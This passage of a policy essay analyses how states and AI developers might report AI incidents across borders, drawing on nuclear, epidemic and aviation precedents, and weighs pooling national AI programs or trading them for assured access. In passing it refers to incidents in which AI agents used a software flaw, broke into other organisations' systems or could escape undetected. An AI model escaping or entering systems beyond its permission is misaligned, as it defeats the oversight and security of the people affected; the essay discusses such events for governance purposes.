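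For a state without a developer, s is zero, so the state only gains from the agreement. If a national program then produces 10 percent of the incidents, the state's average gain per incident falls from 2 to 1.3, and joining is still worthwhile. But if public ownership raises the state's loss per report it makes from 5 to 20, the state loses 0.2 per incident on average and stays out. National programs therefore make the exchange more balanced, but they also give more governments a reason to hide incidents.

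More developers also means more incidents to learn from and more recipients who could misuse a report. An attacker could copy the method it describes, a competitor could use it to win customers, and a rival government could learn what an unreleased model can do. If each recipient independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak is 5 percent with one recipient and 37 percent with nine.

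Developers can reduce this risk by sharing less detail. Irregular's other customers needed to know only that its test machines might be connected to the internet, and that information would not have helped an attacker much. OpenAI gave the vendor details of the software flaw its models had used so that the vendor could fix it. Developers could usually put the practical warning in a first alert and share the technique only with a smaller group.

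### Nuclear accidents

Governments have faced this problem before with nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If a member has an accident releasing radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety, it must immediately notify the IAEA and any country that could be affected. It must also give the time, place and nature of the accident and keep the information up to date.

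The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and each state judges for itself whether a release is serious enough to report. Japan notified the IAEA after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which it could not have hidden. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no state reported an accident. Masson and colleagues (2019) traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied responsibility. Other countries learned of the release through monitoring, but they could not make the source admit it.

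In 1989, the companies that run reactors set up a second system, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members report events to each other and send engineers to review each other's plants, and WANO keeps the reviews confidential. Nearly every operator of a commercial reactor belongs to it, including many state-owned ones, so state ownership does not have to prevent operators from sharing incidents.

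Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), about the American group on which WANO was modeled, explains why competitors and strangers would be so open with each other. An accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share a similar interest, because one disaster could bring strict regulation for everyone. But reactor operators in different countries rarely compete for customers, while an AI developer may lose customers to a rival after an embarrassing incident. National programs that mainly serve their own countries resemble the reactor operators in this respect more than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

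### Epidemics

China hid the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003. Two years later, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted new International Health Regulations. A government must assess a worrying outbreak within 48 hours and, if it could be an international emergency, notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The government has to report an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to travel or trade restrictions.

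The WHO can also act on unofficial information and ask a government to confirm it. On 31 December 2019, for example, WHO staff found online reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and the next day it asked China for information. A government that doesn't report an outbreak therefore risks being asked about it publicly and having no answer.

The regulations have been much less successful at protecting states that report. After Mexico reported a new strain of flu in 2009, several countries stopped flights from Mexico and banned its pork, although people can't catch flu from eating pork. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days Britain, the EU and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for its skill at finding new variants. The regulations require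 countries to justify such measures, but the WHO can't block the measures.

AI incidents could bring similar penalties. A government might ban a foreign model as soon as the developer's home country reported a problem, even if domestic models had the same flaw. Such a ban might sometimes be sensible, but if every report led to one, states would have good reason to look less carefully for problems in their own developers' models.

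### Aviation

In December 1974, an airliner's crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood a similar instruction at the same airport and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

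The American aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers describe mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The regulator chose NASA largely because it can't fine anyone. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator usually won't penalize them for it. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

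International aviation rules require the country where an airliner crashes to notify the countries where the plane was registered, operated, designed and built, and each may send a representative to the investigation. The investigation is meant to prevent accidents, and the rules keep it separate from any effort to assign blame. States usually comply, but not always when their own armed forces are at fault. Iran denied for three days in January 2020 that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner, and the Soviet Union hid the flight recorders of the Korean airliner it had shot down in 1983.

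National AI programs could face the same problem as these two cases. Most air accidents embarrass an airline or a manufacturer, so a government can investigate them without accusing itself. That would be harder after an accident at a state AI developer, especially one that also worked for the military. The problem isn't hopeless, since WANO's state-owned members do share information, but they share it with fellow operators, out of public view.

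### Applying this to AI

States reported most reliably when someone else was likely to discover the event anyway. Outsiders notice only some AI incidents. Hugging Face caught the agent in its systems, but the two organizations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and a model that escapes without entering anyone else's systems leaves little for outsiders to find. Testing firms can report some of the incidents that outsiders miss. Irregular knew about incidents at four companies, so requiring such firms to tell a public body would have made disclosure depend less on each company's willingness to speak. The requirement would also cover national developers that hired the same firms, though not those that tested only in-house.

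Those who report incidents also need real protection. Under EU law, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but the Commission can still investigate and fine the developer. Regulators could copy aviation's narrower promise that developers will face no penalty for an honest mistake they report promptly and a heavy penalty for hiding one. Governments would also have to promise not to ban a model solely because its home country had reported an incident. They would need a way to hold each other to that promise, and the health regulations have no such mechanism.

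Independent investigators can help separate learning from blame. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, agreed to examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents, and UK AISI plans to have it review the British incident. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and let its employees share confidential information. METR's role is therefore partly that of an air accident investigator, but only where a developer invites it. A government with a national program might refuse to let in an American group, but it could find a team from several countries' institutes easier to accept.

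Finally, a reporting state should get something in return. The leading American companies already have a voluntary arrangement to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No national program's developer is among them. Felstead adds that fear of antitrust law may deter even these companies from cooperating more closely. Admitting developers such as Noetra or Mistral would give them early warnings, which they could lose if they didn't report their own failures. It would also increase the number of people who might leak information, so the most sensitive details would still have to stay with those who can fix the problem.

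Governments could start with a duty like the one in the nuclear convention. If a model built or tested in one country breaks into systems in another, the first country's government would have to notify the second's. The affected country has the strongest claim to know and may well find out anyway. Near misses that stay within one country would need a confidential channel like NASA's, because no foreign government would know to ask about them.

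## Can national programs help coordination, or be pooled or traded away?

The case against national programs assumes that their contributions to safety don't make up for the trouble they cause. Supporters dispute this. Others agree that extra developers are a problem and want fewer of them. States could merge their programs, or they could accept reliable access to foreign models, which would give them less reason to build their own.

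### What a state with a developer can contribute

A government that has paid for a large training run has people who know how such runs go wrong, what safety training can achieve and where a developer could hide something. They can judge a foreign company's claim that a test is impractical or a safeguard is sound. Few governments can do this now. In a 2026 Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures.

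Such a government also has something to bargain with. If it asks to inspect another country's developer, it can offer inspections of its own developer in return. It can also promise to test a model before publishing it, or to withhold it.

A domestic model makes a country less exposed to decisions in Washington. A country that relies entirely on American models may hesitate to support a rule that the American government dislikes. Even a weaker model of its own gives it more freedom to support such a rule. A domestic model could also limit the damage from a technical failure at the major AI providers. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure at these providers could disrupt banking, healthcare and food distribution worldwide.

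Finally, governments accept rules more readily when they helped write them. France stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades but followed the export rules it had negotiated with other nuclear suppliers. A state with an AI developer has the expertise and a reason to help draft AI rules.

The expertise argument is the easiest to challenge, because the British and Singaporean institutes led the International Network's joint tests although neither government has funded a frontier-scale model. Britain's institute has attracted interest from other countries, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Training experience may matter more for verifying a slowdown, since inspectors would have to recognize a disguised training run. The bargaining argument is stronger, but much of what the state can offer is restraint by a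 developer that would not exist without the national program.

### The steel mill precedent

Economists often advise countries to specialize in what they do relatively well and import the rest. For most middle powers, that means not training large models. The essay *Against Comparative Advantage* challenges this advice with the history of POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker.

In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to concentrate on machinery instead of steel, because it thought the country had no comparative advantage in steel. South Korea lacked iron ore, domestic demand was limited, and the world's most efficient producer was in neighboring Japan. The US Export-Import Bank declined to lend for a steel mill. South Korea built one anyway, and by 1985 POSCO had lower production costs than Japan's Nippon Steel. The essay concludes that countries partly create their comparative advantages by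 investing, so a weak starting position does not show that a program will fail.

POSCO is a single case, chosen because it succeeded. A steel mill also stays useful for decades, whereas an AI model can fall behind within months. The essay's plan avoids this second problem because it doesn't require governments to compete at the frontier. State-backed labs would instead improve on the best open-weight models, giving their countries a fallback. The essay's author, who worked on the British taskforce that decided against paying for a "BritGPT", still thinks access to American frontier models should come first. A better fallback would give a state more leverage in negotiations over that access and reduce American companies' power to set prices.

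If many governments followed this advice, the number of states able to lead would stay the same. But the essay also expresses the hope that the labs' models will encourage American companies to publish stronger ones. Stronger published models would help states that fear being cut off, but would also make misuse harder to prevent.

### Preparing for the effects instead

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks middle powers have almost no influence over how American and Chinese companies develop AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that a frontier company can enlist the US government against any foreign rule that becomes a real burden, and that the United Nations can't act against a major power's wishes. He says foreign regulation worked best while few politicians were paying attention, and now many are. He also argues that attempts to regulate from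 abroad backfire, because American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as a European import.

He wants middle powers to prepare defenses against criminals and hostile states that use AI. He also wants them to plan for their economies, because a country whose workers lose their jobs to American AI can't easily tax the companies that gain. If governments neglect these problems, wars or desperate attempts to halt AI development could make the arrival of more advanced systems more dangerous.

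Leicht also criticizes safety advocates for hesitating to support European computing and frontier models out of fear of adding another party to the race. He considers such projects economically unwise, but argues that a movement that asks a country to put the world's interests ahead of its own loses influence there.

The events of 2026 partly contradict Leicht's view of regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public, and the Commission reportedly plans to formally investigate both companies. The EU's influence will face a harder test if the investigations lead to expensive demands and Washington objects. The EU has this influence because of its large market and would have it without Mistral, so even if Leicht underrates foreign regulation, its successes are not an argument for national models.

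He does allow one possibility, that middle powers in a position of strength might become a third center of influence over AI development, but a mid-sized national model would not put them in that position.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues are also pessimistic, writing in March 2026 that the political economy of AI made binding coordination "close to impossible". The United States can regulate its own companies at any time, so it sees no reason to constrain them by treaty. China can't accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights and training processes. Middle powers fear losing access to frontier technology, so they are less inclined toward strict rules.

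A national program directly affects only the last of these obstacles, and could ease or worsen it. A government with a fallback has less to fear from Washington, but it may also want to shield its own developer from regulation.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable and giving AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency. States can do all of this without training a model.

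Their view has held up fairly well. The incidents of July led to a US–China channel and the Paris Call, but not to binding limits. In December, Krasodomski (2026), one of the paper's authors, still saw a role for a middle power. *How the UK should push for safer AI* argues that Britain, which has no national model, can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China.

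### When a program adds an actor

How much a national program matters depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie article (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), describes four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the size of the gap between the best systems and cheap ones, such as open-source models. The scenarios are called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

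In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and the leaders are far ahead. A few companies build systems that others can't copy, partly because these companies have learned to block distillation, and the American lead over China grows. The United States is able to restrict access and has a reason to do so.

The table applies the two variables to the question of whether a national program adds an actor near the frontier, which the Carnegie article does not address.

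| Progress | Gap | What a national program can do | Does it add an actor near the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Provide a fallback that keeps losing ground | No, unless many states pool their resources |
| Slow | Large | Catch up over several years | Yes, if the state spends heavily |
| Fast | Small | Stay close by copying the leaders | Yes, while there are leaders to copy |
| Slow | Small | Match the leaders fairly cheaply | Yes, as could many other states |

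Governments would most want their own model in Chokepoint World, but a modest program would achieve the least there. A slowdown in that world would need the consent of very few states. Public money is most likely to create a serious new competitor when progress is slow and the gap is large. When the gap is small, many states can get close to the frontier, and an agreement to slow down has to include those that could keep advancing without a leader to copy.

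At the end of 2026, progress is fast and the gap between open models and the leading ones is fairly small. Leicht predicted in June that this gap, then about four months, would grow. In December, Sebastian Raschka estimated it at about three months, though the two figures may not be comparable. If the leading companies release less or find a way to prevent distillation, the world could quickly move toward Chokepoint World.

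### Merging national developers

Canada and Germany offer the clearest existing example of pooling. On 16 September 2026, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement, which regulators still had to approve. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

In October, Canada announced an investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, which promised to stay Canadian, according to Potter (2026) in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*. The German government also took a stake, for a symbolic one euro, and secured special rights, according to the dpa report *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*.

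The merger reduces two developers to one, but it hardly changes the race, because Aleph Alpha had already stopped trying to compete with large general-purpose models. It has more effect on which government is responsible for the company's models. If a Cohere model caused a serious incident, each government might expect the other to report it, and both would have a stake to protect. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance which of them reports incidents and whose institute tests the models.

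Brookings proposes pooling on a larger scale. Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share the parts of AI development that need scale, including major training runs, computing and testing. Each country would still control how it adapts and uses the results. Testers would have one base model to examine thoroughly, though they would still have to check whether each country's adaptation had weakened the model's safeguards.

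Money and rivalry are both obstacles. Brookings thinks a credible effort, focused on robotics and industry, would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding sources could provide tens of billions. European governments still compete over where the computers will go, whose company will lead and who will pay.

States can also cooperate without building a joint model. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes that Britain and Canada work together to put AI to practical use. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) likewise argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Because both plans focus on using AI, neither would add another developer.

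### A joint project at the frontier

Leicht has also described what it would take for allied democracies to build a frontier model together. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. The essay's separate estimates add up to about that:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | 80 |
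| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing at the start | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The project would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. That is 80 times as many as the planned Korean and Japanese clusters would have together, though their Rubin chips are newer and faster. Leicht says his figures could be far off and claims only the right order of magnitude. If all went well, the project might release a frontier model within two years of its launch.

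Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join, because they value their relations with Washington. The United States could also tempt members away one at a time with data centers or exemptions from export controls. To discourage this, members would commit most of their money and staff in a form they couldn't withdraw, so they would lose their investment if they left early.

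He dismisses cheaper versions because a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier has to copy the leading models. If the United States withholds its best models, the developer can't copy them, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. But access could be reliable most of the time and fail occasionally. A mediocre model would then be useful as insurance, which is how *Against Comparative Advantage* defends it.

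The joint project might absorb several national developers even if it failed. If it succeeded, it would add a third competitor able to lead, alongside the United States and China. In the race models, one new rival near the front adds more pressure than ten far behind. Pooling can therefore make a slowdown harder even though it reduces the number of developers. But the other powers would have one body to negotiate with instead of several.

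The project's defenses could also make safety coordination harder. Leicht expects the United States to consider blocking chip sales to the project, and he suggests that members respond by threatening to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that the American industry depends on. Governments that had just exchanged such threats would find it harder to agree on inspections. The rules that stop members from leaving would also make them reluctant to halt the project for safety reasons, since they could not get their money back.

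Much depends on how the members make decisions. Suppose seven governments run the project, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of supporting a safety limit on the next model.

- If all seven must agree to impose the limit, the chance is 21 percent, the same as for seven separate developers that must all accept it.
- If a majority is enough, the chance is 97 percent.
- If all seven must approve each new training run, any one of them can insist on the limit, and it is almost certain to apply.

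Requiring every member's approval is the safest of these rules, but also the slowest. A coalition in a hurry to catch up would resist it, and Leicht's design keeps governments out of technical decisions for the sake of speed. Majority voting on safety limits would be a reasonable compromise.

Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, because treasuries would have to risk huge sums on a speculative project. In a June interview with Reed (2026), *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

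### Access in return for commitments

States could accept a guarantee that makes a frontier program less necessary, instead of merging their programs. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a 2026 memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, discusses assured access, in which the United States would guarantee a country access to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. The memo draws on a workshop held five days after the June cut-off. It argues that even countries that can mostly rely on "good enough" models will want the best ones for a few purposes.

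The memo identifies three obstacles:

- Many countries do not currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner.
- The bargain works best with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Others have little to offer.
- Governments in much of the world worry more about jobs and dependence than about catastrophic risks, so safety commitments mean little to them.

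The last two problems matter less for the states most likely to approach the frontier, where the main problem is trust. South Korea and Japan supply memory chips and chipmaking equipment that American companies need, and Korean ministers already cite cybersecurity as a reason to build national models.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a cut-off would cost a state 100, and a national program costs 5 a year and would prevent 60 percent of that loss.

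| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Expected yearly cost without a program | Expected yearly cost with a program | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 15 | 11 | Build |
| 10 percent | 10 | 9 | Build |
| 5 percent | 5 | 7 | Rely on access |

A guarantee that lowers the chance from 15 to 5 percent saves the state 6 a year, so the state would accept safety commitments that cost up to 6 a year in return. A guarantee that lowers the chance only to 10 percent saves it 2 a year, and the state still builds its own program. Governments would therefore make few safety commitments in return for a guarantee they only half believe, and they would still build their own programs.

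### Making the guarantee believable

Assured access resembles the American security guarantees that kept some states from building nuclear weapons, except that the main threat is the United States itself, which would be promising not to cut a country off. A state would notice immediately if the United States broke that promise, and a short interruption would do far less damage than a failed nuclear guarantee. But governments have seen how quickly access can end. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the US government cut them off.

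Allies could make it harder for the United States to cut off their access to American AI models. Leicht recommends that middle powers build data centers and offer the capacity to American AI companies. In return, the companies would sell in those countries any model they sell in the United States. He recommends making these deals with the companies because an unrelated political dispute could derail a deal with Washington. If the US government later tried to restrict access, the companies would lobby against it to protect their investments.

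Lobbying might delay or shorten a restriction, but a private contract does not override an export control. Anthropic objected to the June order but obeyed it. A reliable guarantee would probably need the government's signature as well, and ideally a law that the next president couldn't easily reverse.

Leicht's condition of equal access has a safety advantage that he doesn't mention. It would let the United States withdraw a model that proved dangerous, provided it withdrew the model from everyone, whereas a guarantee of access without exceptions would prevent any withdrawal. The June order would have violated the equal access condition because it applied only to foreign nationals.

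Allies could also threaten to retaliate. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to *The Moonshot*, suggests that middle powers first combine their positions in the AI supply chain to bargain for access, and build a joint model only if that fails. The Netherlands alone has gained little from ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, because the United States can retaliate over security, finance or trade. A coalition might withstand more pressure. It could break up just as a joint model project could, but trying it would cost much less. The Stanford memo warns that such leverage may work only once, because the other side will then look for new suppliers.

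Middle powers could also threaten to turn to China. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that they should help the United States compete with China in return for access, and be willing to switch sides if the United States refuses. This might get them access, but it would be bad for safety. If the United States and China compete to supply the same countries, each has a reason to ask for weaker commitments, as nuclear exporters did before they agreed on common terms. To avoid this, the two would have to agree on minimum safety conditions for their customers.

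### What a state gives up

Even a believable guarantee doesn't cover every risk of depending on a supplier. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes three: the supplier can raise its prices, reduce supply when computing is scarce, or cut the customer off. Being able to switch suppliers helps with prices. Data centers in several countries make shortages less harmful, though nobody can stockpile AI capability. Leicht suggests preparing for a complete cut-off with secure domestic computing for national security and a weaker model that allies share as a fallback. European countries could share Mistral in this way, which would cost less than each having its own developer.

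A state that gives up its program entirely also loses its researchers, who will leave if they have no models to train. It would soon have little to restart from, unlike a state under nuclear protection that kept its civilian reactors. As its bargaining position weakened, the supplier could demand more for the same access.

An access agreement could make up for some of this. The supplier could let the ally's evaluators test new models before release and work inside the supplier's AI companies, so the ally would still have people who understand frontier systems. The ally could also keep a smaller national program for local languages and industry. According to the Stanford memo, most countries are likely to combine foreign access with some domestic capacity anyway.

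The commitments should reflect what matters for safety. Asking an ally to close a modest program would cause resentment and gain little. It would be more useful for the ally to test its models, report incidents and protect strong models from theft. For a country like South Korea, which may come near the frontier, the most valuable promise would be to accept the same limits as the leading states if they agree to slow down. This promise would restrict South Korea only if the leading states also slowed down, and it would remove one of their reasons for refusing to do so.
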